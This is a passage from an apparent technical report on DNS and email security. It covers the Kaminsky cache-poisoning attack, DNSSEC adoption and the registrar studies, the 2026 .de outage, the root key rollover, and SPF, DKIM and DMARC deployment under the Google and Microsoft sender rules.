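Between the redesign and the signing of the root, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky showed that forging DNS answers was much easier than most operators believed. A forger had to guess the number on the resolver's question, one of 65,536 possibilities, and get a reply in before the real one. If the real answer arrived first, the resolver stored it, often for hours, and the forger had to wait for it to expire before trying again.

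In 2008 Kaminsky found a way for an attacker to try again immediately. The attacker asks the resolver for names that don't exist, such as 1.bank.example and 2.bank.example. The resolver has no stored answer for any of them, so each request starts a new race. The forged reply refers the resolver to a name server for the whole of bank.example, at an address the attacker controls, so a single success lets him control the resolver's answers for every name in the domain.

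Software makers kept the details secret and released patches together on 8 July 2008. A patched resolver sends each question from a randomly chosen port, a number that identifies a connection on a computer, and ignores replies that arrive at any other port. The forger now has to guess the port number too. A forger who can get in 100 forged replies per race needs about 655 races on average without the patch, and about 42 million with it if there are 64,000 possible ports.

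The patch was much easier to deploy than DNSSEC because it protected an operator's users as soon as the operator installed it, and domain owners did not have to do anything. The patch does not protect against an attacker who can read the resolver's queries or divert them on their way to the name server, because that attacker can see both numbers. DNSSEC does protect signed names in those cases.

Central operators went ahead with DNSSEC after the patch, which doesn't fit the view that the patch reduced the pressure to adopt it. Chung and colleagues attribute some of DNSSEC's later growth to Kaminsky's attack, and Internet News' *VeriSign Signs .com for DNSSEC* (2011) presented the signing of .com as the result of years of effort after his disclosure. The US internet provider Comcast was checking signatures on all its customers' lookups by January 2012, and Google's public resolver followed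 in March 2013.

Slides from NANOG, the North American network operators' group, put the number of signed .com names at 4,096 in October 2011, when .com had more than 90 million names. The patch may well have removed the only threat urgent enough to persuade domain owners to sign. But it can't be the main reason they didn't, because they had already ignored DNSSEC for the eleven years before it.

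### Signed names with no parent record

Chung and colleagues scanned about 147 million names under .com, .net and .org every day for 21 months, ending in December 2016. Only 0.6% of .com names and 1.0% of .org names had published keys. About 30% of the names with keys had no DS record, so no resolver could validate them.

A few large hosting companies accounted for most of the missing DS records. Loopia, a Swedish company, ran the name servers for 131,726 signed names under the three suffixes. Only one of those names had a DS record, and that record was invalid. Some hosts were also careless with keys. More than 132,000 names shared one key, so anyone who stole it could have forged records for all of them.

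To measure how many resolvers check signatures, the team sent lookups from 403,355 computers, which together used 59,513 resolvers. Of these resolvers, 83% requested signatures but only 12% checked them. Earlier studies had counted requests for signatures in name server logs, a method that greatly overstates how many resolvers check them.

For a second study, *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment* (2017), Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues bought a domain from each of the 20 most popular registrars and tried to sign it as an ordinary customer would. First they used the registrar as the DNS host, which is the simplest arrangement because one company can then create the keys and send the DS record itself. Only three of the 20 offered DNSSEC. GoDaddy charged $35 a year for it, and 0.02% of the names it hosted had working DNSSEC. OVH offered it free to customers who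 asked, and 25.9% of the names it hosted had working DNSSEC. NameCheap turned it on by default, but only for some of its plans.

The researchers then moved each name to their own name servers and tried to give the registrar a DS record. Eleven of the 20 registrars accepted one. Nine of these didn't check it against the domain's key, so a copying error could have taken the name offline for users of validating resolvers. During a web chat, one customer service agent installed the record on a stranger's domain. Another registrar, from a second group tested because it had many signed names, accepted a new record by email from an address not linked to the account. An attacker could have replaced a victim's record with their own in the same way.

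Customers who used a separate DNS host often gave up or didn't realise they had a step left. At Cloudflare, which signs a zone when the customer clicks a button, 39% of names with keys had no DS record at the end of 2016, even though their owners had chosen to turn DNSSEC on.

Software can now do the copying. The DNS host publishes the DS record it wants in the customer's own zone, and the registry finds it and copies it into the parent zone. When the host changes a key, it signs this request with the old key. A newly signed name has no trusted old key, so the host publishes the first request under its own domain, which already has a chain of trust. In 2017 Chung and colleagues knew of one registry, the Czech one, that accepted automatic requests. By February 2026 several more national registries accepted them, including those of Switzerland, Sweden and South Africa.

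In July 2026 the IETF published Sheng and Thomassen's *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation*, which requires registries and registrars to refuse any automatic change that would break validation. It also recommends that resolvers keep a new DS record for only 5 to 15 minutes at first, so that a domain's owner can quickly undo a mistake.

The biggest gap is .com, which has 159.4 million names, or 42% of all domains. Registries for general suffixes like .com can't automate DS records without approval from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the DNS. APNIC reported in February that differences between the national systems were delaying this, and the new guidance is meant to resolve them.

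### Paying registrars to sign

The Dutch and Swedish registries found another way to get DS records into their zones. The Dutch registry gave registrars a discount of €0.28 a year for each correctly signed .nl name, and the Swedish one gave 10 kronor, about $1.10, for each .se name. Both tested every signed name daily, and registrars with many faulty names risked losing the discount. At the end of 2016, 51.6% of .nl names and 46.7% of .se names had published keys, compared with 0.7% under .com. (The team's other paper cites a much lower figure for Sweden, 14%.)

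National habits could explain some of this difference, but the behaviour of individual companies is harder to explain without the discounts. Loopia published keys and signatures for its customers' names under every suffix in the study, yet by default it uploaded DS records only for .se. The Dutch company KPN uploaded them by default only for .nl. When the researchers bought a .com name from each company, moved it to an outside name server and asked for a DS record, both companies installed one. Both could therefore complete the chain for .com, but they did it automatically only where they earned a discount.

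The discount also seems to have indirectly increased signing under other suffixes. PCExtreme, another Dutch host, raised its share of fully signed .com, .net and .org names from 0.44% to 98.3% in ten days in March 2015, although none of those registries paid for it. A host that has built signing systems for .nl can extend them to other names at little extra cost.

The Czech registry combined rebates with free training for registrars and help with marketing. CircleID's *DNSSEC Update from ICANN 42 in Dakar* (2011) reports that 17% of its names were signed by late 2011, and the Internet Society's *State of DNSSEC Deployment 2016* (2016) puts the share at over 50% five years later. Because the registry combined these measures, its results can't show how much the rebates contributed on their own. In all three countries, the registry dealt with a limited number of registrars, each of which could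 sign thousands of names at once without asking the owners to learn anything.

### More checking than signing

DNSSEC's problem is that signing lags behind checking, whereas in routing it ran well ahead. About 36% of users had validating resolvers in 2025, and roughly 40% did in November 2026.

APNIC measures this with online advertisements, as *Rolling the root key* (2026) describes. Each advertisement makes the user's device try to fetch an object from a name with a deliberately bad signature. If the device can't find the address, all the resolvers it tried must be checking signatures. The result counts users, so it can be far higher than a count of resolvers like Chung's 12%. When Google or Comcast turns on validation, millions of people get it without doing anything, but signing takes a separate decision for each domain, or at least for each host.

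The number of signed names is still growing, but slowly. Verisign (2026) reported 795,410 more DS records worldwide in February 2026 than in October 2025. Even if all of them had been for .com names, they would have raised the share of .com names with DNSSEC by only half a percentage point.

Counting names may mislead, since a few popular names receive most of the lookups. In 2024 Huston therefore looked at queries to Cloudflare's public resolver and found that 3.2% were for signed names. He multiplied this by the third of users who had validating resolvers, and estimated that validation protected about 1% of lookups. The share of queries for signed names had risen to 10.36% by September 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026). With 40% of users now using validating resolvers, Huston's method would give about 4%. This estimate is rough because Cloudflare's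 users may not be typical and the share of signed queries has recently fluctuated a good deal.

### Whether DNSSEC is still worth having

Huston doubts that the effort still makes sense. His main reason is Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts web connections and makes a site prove its name with a certificate. If a forged DNS answer sends a browser to the wrong machine, the attacker normally has no valid certificate for the site, and the browser warns the user. The browser gives the same warning when the DNS answer is right but a false route has diverted the traffic, which DNSSEC can't detect.

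He also thinks DNSSEC burdens the wrong people. A website's owner can set up TLS with a certificate authority and visitors benefit at once, whereas DNSSEC requires parent zones and resolvers to do extra work for someone else's benefit. Signatures also make DNS replies longer, and a reply that doesn't fit in one packet can require a second, slower request. The browser usually can't tell whether the resolver checked the signatures, so it has to verify the site's certificate anyway. In 2024 the most heavily used names of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Facebook were all unsigned. These companies have plenty of DNS engineers, so ignorance or bad web forms can't explain their choice.

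Even a user with a validating resolver is not fully protected. The resolver marks a checked answer with a single bit, which anyone on an unencrypted path between the resolver and the user can change. When validation fails, the resolver reports a general server error. APNIC found that more than a third of the time, the user's device then asks a different resolver, which may not check signatures.

DNSSEC's defenders reply that the web is only one use of DNS. To deliver mail to example.com, a sending server looks up the domain's MX record, which names the server that receives its mail. An attacker who forges this record can name his own server, for which he has a valid certificate. A TLS check of that server's name then succeeds, and he gets the mail. APNIC's *Sunrise DNS over TLS, sunset DNSSEC?* (2018) accepts that TLS makes signed addresses redundant but calls DNSSEC "an absolute requirement"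 for records that, like MX, refer the user to another name.

Some defenders would also use DNSSEC to replace certificate authorities. A 2012 standard called DANE lets a domain owner publish the site's TLS key in signed DNS. *Against against DNS*, a 2025 post to a cryptography mailing list, argues that this is more secure because the browser would depend on one root key instead of many authorities. Huston agrees that DANE might have won if it had existed in the mid-1990s. By the time it was ready, browsers and websites already relied on certificates, and switching would have cost too much.

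The way certificates are issued provides a better argument for DNSSEC. The Softaculous attacker got a real certificate by using a false route to divert the authority's ownership check. These checks often look for a code in the domain's DNS records, so a forged DNS answer can have the same result, and TLS then doesn't protect visitors. Huston acknowledges that attackers can mislead automated issuers by hijacking a name. Signing directly benefits the domain's owner in this case, as long as the authority checks the signatures, even if visitors' resolvers don't.

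Certificate authorities have begun to validate DNSSEC when they issue certificates for signed domains. DigiCert, one of the large ones, planned to start on 3 March 2026, following a change in the industry's rules. A broken signature can now block a certificate, but a domain without DNSSEC can still get one as before. Realtime Register's *DigiCert DNSSEC validation update start date postponed to 3 March 2026*, a notice from a registrar, told customers without DNSSEC that they need do nothing, and those with it to review their configuration before that date. It also "strongly" recommended that customers verify that DNSSEC "has not been enabled" on any domain they use for certificates.

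## DNSSEC failures: the .de outage and the change of root key

A validating resolver rejects answers that fail validation, because it can't distinguish a forged answer from a genuine one that the zone's operator signed incorrectly. In May 2026 a faulty key change at the German registry made many .de names unreachable for about three hours. In October ICANN replaced the root key, on which all DNSSEC validation depends, and only scattered systems failed.

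### Three keys with one number

DENIC, the registry for .de, signs its zone with hardware security modules in two data centres. These devices store private keys and make signatures with them. In April 2026 DENIC introduced the third version of its signing system since 2011, which combines standard software with its own programs. It had tested the system beforehand, and outside auditors had examined it.

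On 5 May the system carried out a routine replacement of the key that signs .de's records. One of DENIC's own programs should have created a single key pair and loaded it into every module. A coding error made it create a separate pair for each of three modules instead, as DENIC's *Final Report* explains. All three pairs had the same identifying number, 33834. According to DENIC's *Analysis of the DNS outage on 5 May 2026* (2026), the software treated them as identical and published only one of the public keys. All three modules then signed records, each with its own private key.

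Each DNSSEC signature includes the number of the key that made it. A resolver that received a signature numbered 33834 checked it against the published key with that number. The check succeeded for the records signed by the module that held the matching private key, about a third of the total, and failed for the rest. The record that holds the zone's version number needs a new signature after every update, so its signature was sometimes valid and sometimes not.

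DENIC's tests missed the error because the test system had only one module. With one module, a program that makes a key for each module behaves like one that makes a single key for all of them. A trial run of the new system alongside the old one didn't reveal the problem either.

Three monitoring programs detected the bad signatures in the live zone, but DENIC failed to process their alerts correctly, so nobody intervened promptly. DENIC updates its very large zone piece by piece, so it also had no complete copy of each new version to check before publication. It has since decided to validate part of the zone before publishing and to prepare a faster switch to a valid backup. It has also suspended further replacements of this key until it improves its testing.

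### Why unsigned names failed too

The outage also affected domains whose owners had never used DNSSEC. For such a domain, say example.de, the .de servers refer a resolver to the domain's own name servers and add a signed statement that the domain has no DS record. If the signature on that statement is bad, the resolver rejects the whole reply, even though the name servers listed in it are correct.

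Only people whose resolvers checked signatures lost access to .de names. In Cloudflare's account, *When DNSSEC goes wrong*, Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley argue that the outage doesn't discredit DNSSEC, since every .de name would also fail if the registry's name servers became unreachable. The comparison is fair in that .de names depend on the registry with or without DNSSEC. But on 5 May the name servers were reachable and gave correct referrals, so the outage came entirely from the security system.

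### Switching the checks off

Cloudflare's public resolver, 1.1.1.1, began returning errors for .de names at about 19:30 UTC. The errors increased over three hours as stored answers expired and the resolver had to ask DENIC's servers again. The error counts overstate the harm, because devices often repeat a failed lookup three or more times. Cloudflare also kept serving expired answers when it couldn't get valid new ones, and the number of successful lookups stayed fairly steady. The expired answers probably helped popular sites most, since a resolver is less likely to have a stored answer for a site that few people visit.

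At 22:17 UTC Cloudflare set its resolver to treat all of .de as unsigned, which ended the errors. Engineers call such an exception a negative trust anchor, and according to the standard that defines it, the main reason to use one is a mistake at a top-level registry. Cloudflare's software didn't have this feature, so its engineers used a general override rule with the same effect. Neuteboom and colleagues write that resolver operators applied exceptions "within an hour", but Cloudflare applied its exception 2 hours and 47 minutes after the first bad signatures.

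During the suspension, an attacker could have forged answers for any .de name looked up through 1.1.1.1, including names that their owners had signed correctly. Cloudflare accepted this risk because the fault was public, confirmed and common to every validating resolver. One participant in its incident room argued that no user would "prefer a SERVFAIL over an unvalidated response" (SERVFAIL is the error that resolvers return). That is probably right for someone trying to open a news site, but less clear for a mail server, which can keep a message and retry later, and so loses little by waiting for an answer it can verify.

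Someone also has to establish that the failure is a mistake and not an attack before suspending the checks. A bug in Cloudflare's resolver made this harder, because it attached the error code for unreachable name servers instead of the one for a bad signature. When Taiwan's route records expired, by contrast, routers automatically accepted the routes as "not found", so no operator had to decide anything.

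### How a resolver learns a new root key

The root has no parent zone to authenticate its key, so each validating resolver must store a copy. If ICANN started signing with a new key that a resolver didn't have, the resolver would reject the root's new signatures and eventually be unable to look up any names.

IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, from the part of ICANN that manages the root, explains that resolvers can receive a new key in a software update or learn it automatically. An administrator can also install it by hand. The automatic method works in four steps:

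1. ICANN adds the new key to the root's published list of keys, and the old key signs the list.
2. A resolver that sees the new key in a correctly signed list waits at least 30 days, checks that the key is still there, and then trusts it.
3. ICANN starts signing the list with the new key.
4. ICANN marks the old key as revoked, which tells resolvers to stop trusting it.

ICANN planned to replace the root key for the first time in October 2017. A new feature let some resolvers report which keys they trusted by including the keys' numbers in queries to the root servers. Verisign (2026) describes these reports as "noisy". Some resolvers reported keys that the root had never used. Others seemed to have the new key at one moment and only the old one at the next, possibly because several resolvers shared an IP address. ICANN postponed the change for a year and used the time to contact software developers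 and resolver operators.

The change went ahead on 11 October 2018. Four days later, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption, well below the level at which ICANN would have reversed the change. APNIC's *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018) quotes ICANN as saying it had heard of only two internet providers with outages around that time and had not yet been able to investigate the cause. ICANN later wrote that far fewer users had been affected than anyone expected.

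### Why the second change took until 2026

ICANN then aimed to replace the key again in 2021. According to slides by its engineer Roy Arends for NOG.FI, the Finnish network operators' group, the outside representatives who take part in ICANN's key ceremonies couldn't travel during the pandemic, and ICANN abandoned a key it generated in 2023 because the hardware security modules were reaching the end of their life. It generated another in 2024, added it to the root zone on 11 January 2025 and scheduled its first use for 11 October 2026.

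That left 21 months between publication and use, although the automatic method needs only 30 days. The extra time was for resolvers that don't use the automatic method. Verisign pointed out in March 2025 that the operators of those resolvers could still add the key through software updates or by hand. LACNIC, the address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, says that even a few outdated resolvers in large networks can cut off many people.

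Waiting also weakens security, because the longer a key is in use, the longer an attacker has to work out its private half. ICANN's nominal limit for a root key is five years, but the first two each stayed in use for about eight. In *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, Arends (2026) now wants a change every three years. Frequent changes would also give operators more practice.

### Estimating who would lose service

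By July 2026, according to ICANN, more than 95% of the resolvers that reported their keys trusted the new one. This was encouraging but gave little information about users, because many resolvers send no reports and the figure does not account for how many people depend on each resolver.

Geoff Huston of APNIC tried to count users instead, again with online advertisements. Each advertisement made the user's device look up names that test which root keys its resolver trusts. One such name might begin with "root-key-sentinel-is-ta-38696", where 38696 is the number of the new root key. A resolver that supports the test gives the normal answer if it trusts that key and an error if it doesn't. For a name with "not-ta" in place of "is-ta", it does the reverse. Huston first used both kinds of name to test for the old key, which all validating resolvers should have trusted, to find users whose resolvers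 supported the test.

In April 2026, fewer than 20% of users behind validating resolvers appeared to have the new root key. Even among users whose resolvers seemed to support the test, the share was slightly under half. If these figures had been accurate, the October key change would have cut off a large part of the internet.

Huston considered the result improbable. The test is weak because an error from one resolver prompts the user's device to try another, which may not support the test and may return an address. On 20 April he added the "not-ta" question for the new key. The share of users who appeared to trust the key then dropped from 17% to 12%, while 7% appeared not to trust it. Other users got addresses for both names, which can't happen if all their resolvers follow the test's rules. Huston also suspected that the extra lookup made more browsers stop before finishing the test.

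ICANN therefore went ahead without a reliable estimate of how many people would lose service. If there was trouble, it could pause the change, extend its stages or temporarily reverse it, according to SANOG's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), slides from a South Asian network operators' conference.

### What broke on 11 October

ICANN announced on 15 October that it had completed the change as planned, but was still assessing reports that some systems had been affected. JPRS, Japan's domain registry, relayed the statement in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), which gives 11 January 2027 as the date for revoking the old key.

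*Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an article in the German trade newsletter Domain Brief, found no public reports of large outages in the first days of the key change. It did find a complaint from an administrator whose mail servers ran version 22.04 or older of the Ubuntu operating system. The servers could no longer look up signed domains, and mail was piling up. Such failures could appear late, because resolvers may keep the old signed list of keys for up to two days.

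Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, traced another failure to his home router. Its latest official firmware, released on 31 August 2026, still trusted only the old root key. A group that makes alternative firmware for ASUS routers had added the new key in February. The day after the change, Niiranen could open Reddit's main site but not its images, which come from separate domain names. The failed lookups worked when he bypassed validation, but an owner who didn't know about the root key would probably have blamed Reddit.

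ICANN next plans a bigger change, to a different signature method that makes DNS replies shorter. ICANN (2026) proposes that the root have both the old and new keys for about two years, to give resolvers time to add the new one.

### Paying for other people's mistakes

People whose resolvers did no checking noticed neither the bad .de signatures nor the new root key, which gives internet providers a reason not to validate. Validation protects a provider's customers against forgery only for the minority of lookups that involve signed names, but it also means that a registry's mistake can stop them reaching both signed and unsigned names. On the evening of 5 May, customers of a German provider that validated could have trouble with .de sites that opened normally for customers of a competitor that didn't. Those having trouble would have had good reason to blame their own provider.

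Large operators can handle a DNSSEC failure more easily than small ones. Cloudflare had engineers available to confirm the fault with other operators and exempt .de from validation while still validating everything else. A small provider may have nobody available at night who can do this, and the owner of an outdated router may have no simple remedy except to turn validation off for every name. Someone who does that after one failure has little reason to turn it on again.

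These incentives have not caused a general decline in validation. The share of users with validating resolvers was slightly higher in November 2026, after both events, than in 2025. A few large operators account for much of that share, so it can stay steady even if many small operators stop validating.

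## Email: SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Email authentication has spread much further than DNSSEC. By July 2026, nearly half of the million most popular domains had a DMARC record, which lets a domain's owner ask other mail servers to set aside or refuse forged mail. More than half of those owners ask for neither. The large mailbox providers contributed to both results by requiring bulk senders to publish a record but accepting one that makes neither request.

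### Three messages in a bank's name

An email has two sender addresses. The sending server gives the envelope address when it connects to the receiving server, and error reports go to that address. The other address is in the From line, which the reader sees. SMTP lets the sender write anything in either.

Suppose a bank owns bank.example. To use the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the bank publishes a DNS record listing the servers that may send its mail. A receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the connecting machine is on it.

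With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the bank's server signs each message. The signature covers the text and some of the headers, including the From line. The server also includes the name of the signing domain, and the receiver fetches that domain's public key from the DNS to check the signature.

A scammer now writes to a customer as support@bank.example. If he also puts bank.example in the envelope, SPF fails because his server is not on the bank's list. So he puts his own domain, crook.example, in the envelope and signs the message with that domain's key. SPF and DKIM both pass, because the server and the key belong to crook.example, but the customer sees only the bank's address.

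DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) catches this forgery. The receiver checks whether SPF or DKIM passed for the domain in the From line, a requirement called alignment. Under the usual setting, domains that belong to one organisation count as aligned, so a signature from news.bank.example would pass. The scammer's message fails because crook.example is unrelated to bank.example.

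Forwarding can make SPF fail for legitimate mail. In the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, Herr and Levine (2026) give the example of a customer who tells his bank to write to jones@alumni.example.edu, which relays mail to his real mailbox. His mailbox provider receives the message from the university's server, which is not on the bank's list, so SPF fails. But the relay hasn't changed the message, so the bank's DKIM signature is still valid, and one aligned pass is enough for DMARC. The standard therefore forbids domains with the strictest policy from relying on SPF alone.

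A mailing list usually defeats both checks. Suppose someone at the bank posts to a gardening list from a work address. The email consultant John Levine explains on his blog, *Internet and e-mail policy and practice*, that lists put their own address in the envelope to collect error reports. SPF then passes for the list's domain, which doesn't match the bank's. Lists also add a tag to the subject line or a footer to the text, which invalidates the DKIM signature.

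| Message with bank.example in the From line | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged, from the scammer's own server | Passes for crook.example | Passes for crook.example | Fails |
| Genuine, forwarded unchanged | Fails | Passes for bank.example | Passes |
| Genuine, sent on by a mailing list | Passes for the list's domain | Fails | Fails |

A receiver that goes by the DMARC result alone can't tell the gardener's message from the scammer's.

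### None, quarantine and reject

The bank publishes its DMARC record at _dmarc.bank.example. The record sets one of three policies for messages that fail DMARC. With "none", the bank expresses no preference about how receivers handle them. With "quarantine", the bank calls them suspicious, and receivers usually put them in the spam folder. With "reject", the bank considers every failure a clear sign that the sender had no right to use the domain, and asks receivers to refuse the message.

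A strict policy solves the newswire editor's problem of not knowing which companies sign everything. A bank that publishes "reject", unlike one that publishes "none", tells every mail server that its genuine mail passes the check.

The record can also give an address for reports. Participating receivers send a summary, normally once a day, of which servers sent mail in the bank's name and whether it passed. Herr and Levine advise owners to start with "none" and use these reports to find genuine mail that fails, such as mail from a forgotten server or an outside company that sends the bank's newsletters. The owner can tighten the policy after fixing these problems. Finding and fixing them can take many months if an organisation sends some kinds of mail only occasionally.

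The DMARC standard leaves the final decision about a message to the receiver, so a domain that publishes "quarantine" or "reject" can only request that treatment, although surveys describe such a domain as "enforcing". The receiver also chooses what to do when a DNS fault prevents the check. It can fail open by delivering the message, or fail closed by telling the sending server to try again later.

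### Twenty years of standards

The IETF published the first SPF specification in April 2006, as an experiment, and the first DKIM standard in May 2007. Neither dealt with the address in the From line. A group of mailbox providers and large senders announced DMARC in January 2012 to fill that gap. According to EmailKarma's *Preparing your DMARC records for DMARCbis*, the original specification came out in 2015 only as an informational document, but it became widely used.

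The revised version appeared on 19 May 2026. It is a Proposed Standard, the first of the IETF's two levels of standard, and most existing records work with it unchanged. It removed an option to apply a policy to only a percentage of failing mail. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, a workshop paper from the security conference NDSS, point out that this option is weak because an attacker can send twice as many forgeries if receivers quarantine only half of them.

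### Yahoo's change of policy in 2014

Over a weekend in early April 2014, Yahoo changed yahoo.com's DMARC policy to "reject". Mail that Yahoo users sent directly to other people still passed, but mail they sent to mailing lists did not.

Even people who did not use Yahoo could be removed from mailing lists because other members had posted from Yahoo addresses. When a Yahoo user posted to a list, the list sent the message to all its subscribers, and subscribers' providers that followed Yahoo's policy rejected it. List software commonly treats repeated rejections as a sign that a mailbox has closed, and removes the subscriber.

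In *Re: Yahoo DMARC breakage*, a 9 April message to the network operators' list NANOG, Simes (2014) confirmed the problem on several lists he ran and said he had already put every Yahoo address on moderation. In *Yahoo addresses a security problem by breaking every mailing list*, Levine (2014) advised list owners to suspend posting from yahoo.com addresses and tell those users to get an account elsewhere. He changed the software on his own lists to replace Yahoo addresses in the From line with a phrase like "Address redacted". He also complained that Yahoo had given no warning.

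We can only guess at Yahoo's reasons. Some people suspected that it wanted to favour its own list service, Yahoo Groups. Grooten (2014), in *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists*, preferred another explanation, that scammers were abusing the domain heavily and too few people still subscribed to mailing lists for Yahoo to care about them. This explanation fits, because the policy let Yahoo reduce forgery of its own users' addresses at once and left the repairs to volunteers who ran lists elsewhere.

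Herrin (2014), replying to Levine in the NANOG discussion, correctly predicted that list software would have to rewrite the From line. According to Herr and Levine, all list software had adopted some version of this by 2026. Some lists put their own address in the From line. Others turn bob@example.com into something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example, which the list can convert back to forward replies to Bob. The message then passes DMARC because the list's domain is both in the From line and the one that SPF or DKIM authenticates. But the pass shows only that the list sent the message, and readers have to get used to addresses that look rather like forgeries.

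Engineers have spent a decade on alternatives, but none has come into wide use. The best known is the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), in which a mailing list or forwarder records the results of its checks when a message arrives and signs that record. The final receiver can then accept the message even if its original signature is no longer valid. But the receiver has to decide which forwarders to trust, because a scammer can run one and sign a false record.

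Levine, who had criticised Yahoo in 2014, edited the 2026 standard with Todd Herr. It advises domains not to publish "reject" if their users might post to mailing lists, and it forbids receivers to reject a message solely because of that policy. A receiver that has no other information about the message must treat it as if the policy were "quarantine". The editors write that few receivers make any allowance for forwarded mail, and that it is "unlikely that any advice in this document will change that".

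### What the mailbox providers require

For most domain owners, the pressure to publish a DMARC record came from the companies that receive their mail. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced Google's rules in October 2023 and included a supporting statement from Yahoo, which introduced similar rules. Google's rules took effect in February 2024 for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must set up both SPF and DKIM, align the From line with at least one of them, and publish a DMARC record. They must also offer one-click unsubscribing in marketing mail and keep spam complaints below 0.3%.

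A DMARC policy of "none" satisfies the rule. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from alignment, so the rule doesn't repeat the damage of 2014. However, the rule is hard to avoid, because Google counts mail from all of a domain's subdomains together, and a domain that reaches the threshold is permanently classed as a bulk sender.

Google tightened enforcement in stages. In early 2024 it returned temporary errors with a description of the problem, and in April it began rejecting some of the mail that broke the rules. In November 2025 it warned of more temporary and permanent rejections. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) noted that the requirements had not changed.

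The penalties depend on which requirement a sender misses. Google may reject a message or send it to spam if the From line isn't aligned or if SPF and DKIM are missing. For a missing DMARC record, Google's table of penalties lists only the loss of help with delivery problems, but Google also has an error code for slowing down mail from such domains. The table lists the same loss of help for too many spam complaints and for marketing mail without one-click unsubscribe.

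On 2 April 2025, Microsoft announced in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025) that its consumer services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail, would apply similar rules to domains that send them 5,000 or more messages a day. According to *What are the Microsoft Outlook sender requirements?*, a guide from the testing service IntoDNS.ai, Microsoft briefly planned to send offending mail to the junk folder first, but dropped that stage and began rejecting it on 5 May. SPF and DKIM must both pass, according to Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*. Microsoft also accepts a DMARC policy of "none".

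In a comment on the announcement, a reader asked why Microsoft hadn't required "reject". Microsoft replied that it wanted to move towards stricter authentication "without causing major email disruptions". It had left out business mailboxes because companies route mail in complicated ways that can break DMARC. Another reader objected that senders have the same complications and that Microsoft had given them an absurdly short time to comply. They had about a month, compared with the four months Google had given.

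These rules can stop some forgeries even if the domain owner's DMARC policy is "none". Once a domain has reached Microsoft's threshold, every message in its name must be aligned, so a scammer who forges the address of a large online shop breaks Microsoft's rule. But neither Google's rules nor Microsoft's cover business mailboxes, so they do little for an accounts department that receives a forged invoice.

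### Google's figures for the effect

Google had already introduced a milder rule in 2022, which required some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail. Kumaran reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75%.

For 2024, the first year of the bulk-sender rules, Google reported a further fall of 65%, or 265 billion messages. It also said that 50% more bulk senders were following good security practice. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* takes these figures from a report in Forbes. Valimail sells DMARC services, so it has an interest in the rules' success, but it also observed the rush to comply directly, counting 2.5 million domains that added authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024.

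The figures show that the rules changed what senders do, but they are weaker evidence that fraud fell. The count of unauthenticated mail falls when a scammer gives up, but it also falls when an honest company adds a DKIM signature to its newsletter or when a scammer signs with his own domain.

### How many domains ask for enforcement

Most domain owners did only what the providers required. In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin analysed the DNS records of the million most popular domains on 18 July 2026. He found DMARC records at 458,467 of them, and the owners of 46.9% of those domains asked receivers to quarantine or reject all mail that fails DMARC.

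The most common DMARC record contains only the version number and the policy "none", and 58,064 domains publish it in exactly the same form. Another 32,682 publish it without the final semicolon. Together these make up about a fifth of all the records. They give no address for reports, so the owners can't learn who is forging their mail or which of their own servers would fail a stricter policy. Berezin thinks they are starter records that someone copied to satisfy a checklist and never looked at again.

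Other surveys give different results.

| Survey | Domains examined | Date | Share with DMARC | Share of those records asking for quarantine or reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berezin | Top million | 18 July 2026 | About 46% | 46.9% |
| Länge and colleagues | Top 100,000 | 1 April 2025 | 55.6% | 47.0% |
| Chenard | 99,300 of the top 100,000 | 14 August 2026 | 58.1% | 64.0% |

Popularity explains part of the difference in the fourth column, since earlier studies found that higher-ranked domains use DMARC more often. The last column is harder to reconcile because the studies use different criteria. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* counts domains with a policy of quarantine or reject. Länge and colleagues are stricter, classing a domain as unprotected if it has "reject" for its main name but "none" for its subdomains, because a scammer can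 then write from an invented address such as john@support.bank.example.

That definition probably accounts for only a little of the gap. In Länge and colleagues' data, 16.1% of all domains had a main policy of "reject", and 14.7% still qualified after the team excluded those with weaker subdomain policies or partial application. The two surveys were also sixteen months apart and may have ranked domains differently.

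Berezin found that the share of popular domains enforcing DMARC had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. The fall could have happened without owners relaxing their policies, because the list of popular domains changes daily and every newcomer that publishes "none" lowers the share. Länge and colleagues avoided this problem by following the same 100,000 domains from April to December 2025. The share with any DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%, and the share with full rejection and a reporting address rose from 13.1% to 14.8%.

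Progress was slow. Almost nine in ten domains kept the same configuration throughout the eight months. At the start, 19,625 domains had a policy of "none" with reports, which is the standard's recommended starting point. By the end, only about 11% of those had moved to quarantine or rejection with reports.

This is unsurprising given the owner's incentives. Publishing a record with "none" takes a few minutes and satisfies Google and Microsoft. Moving from there to "reject" takes months of reading reports and risks losing genuine mail, and no mailbox provider requires it. In a comment on Berezin's article, a man who runs mail servers for his family wrote that he had considered "quarantine", but he already had trouble getting the big providers to accept his mail, feared making it worse, and had no time to process the reports.

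### The US federal order of 2017

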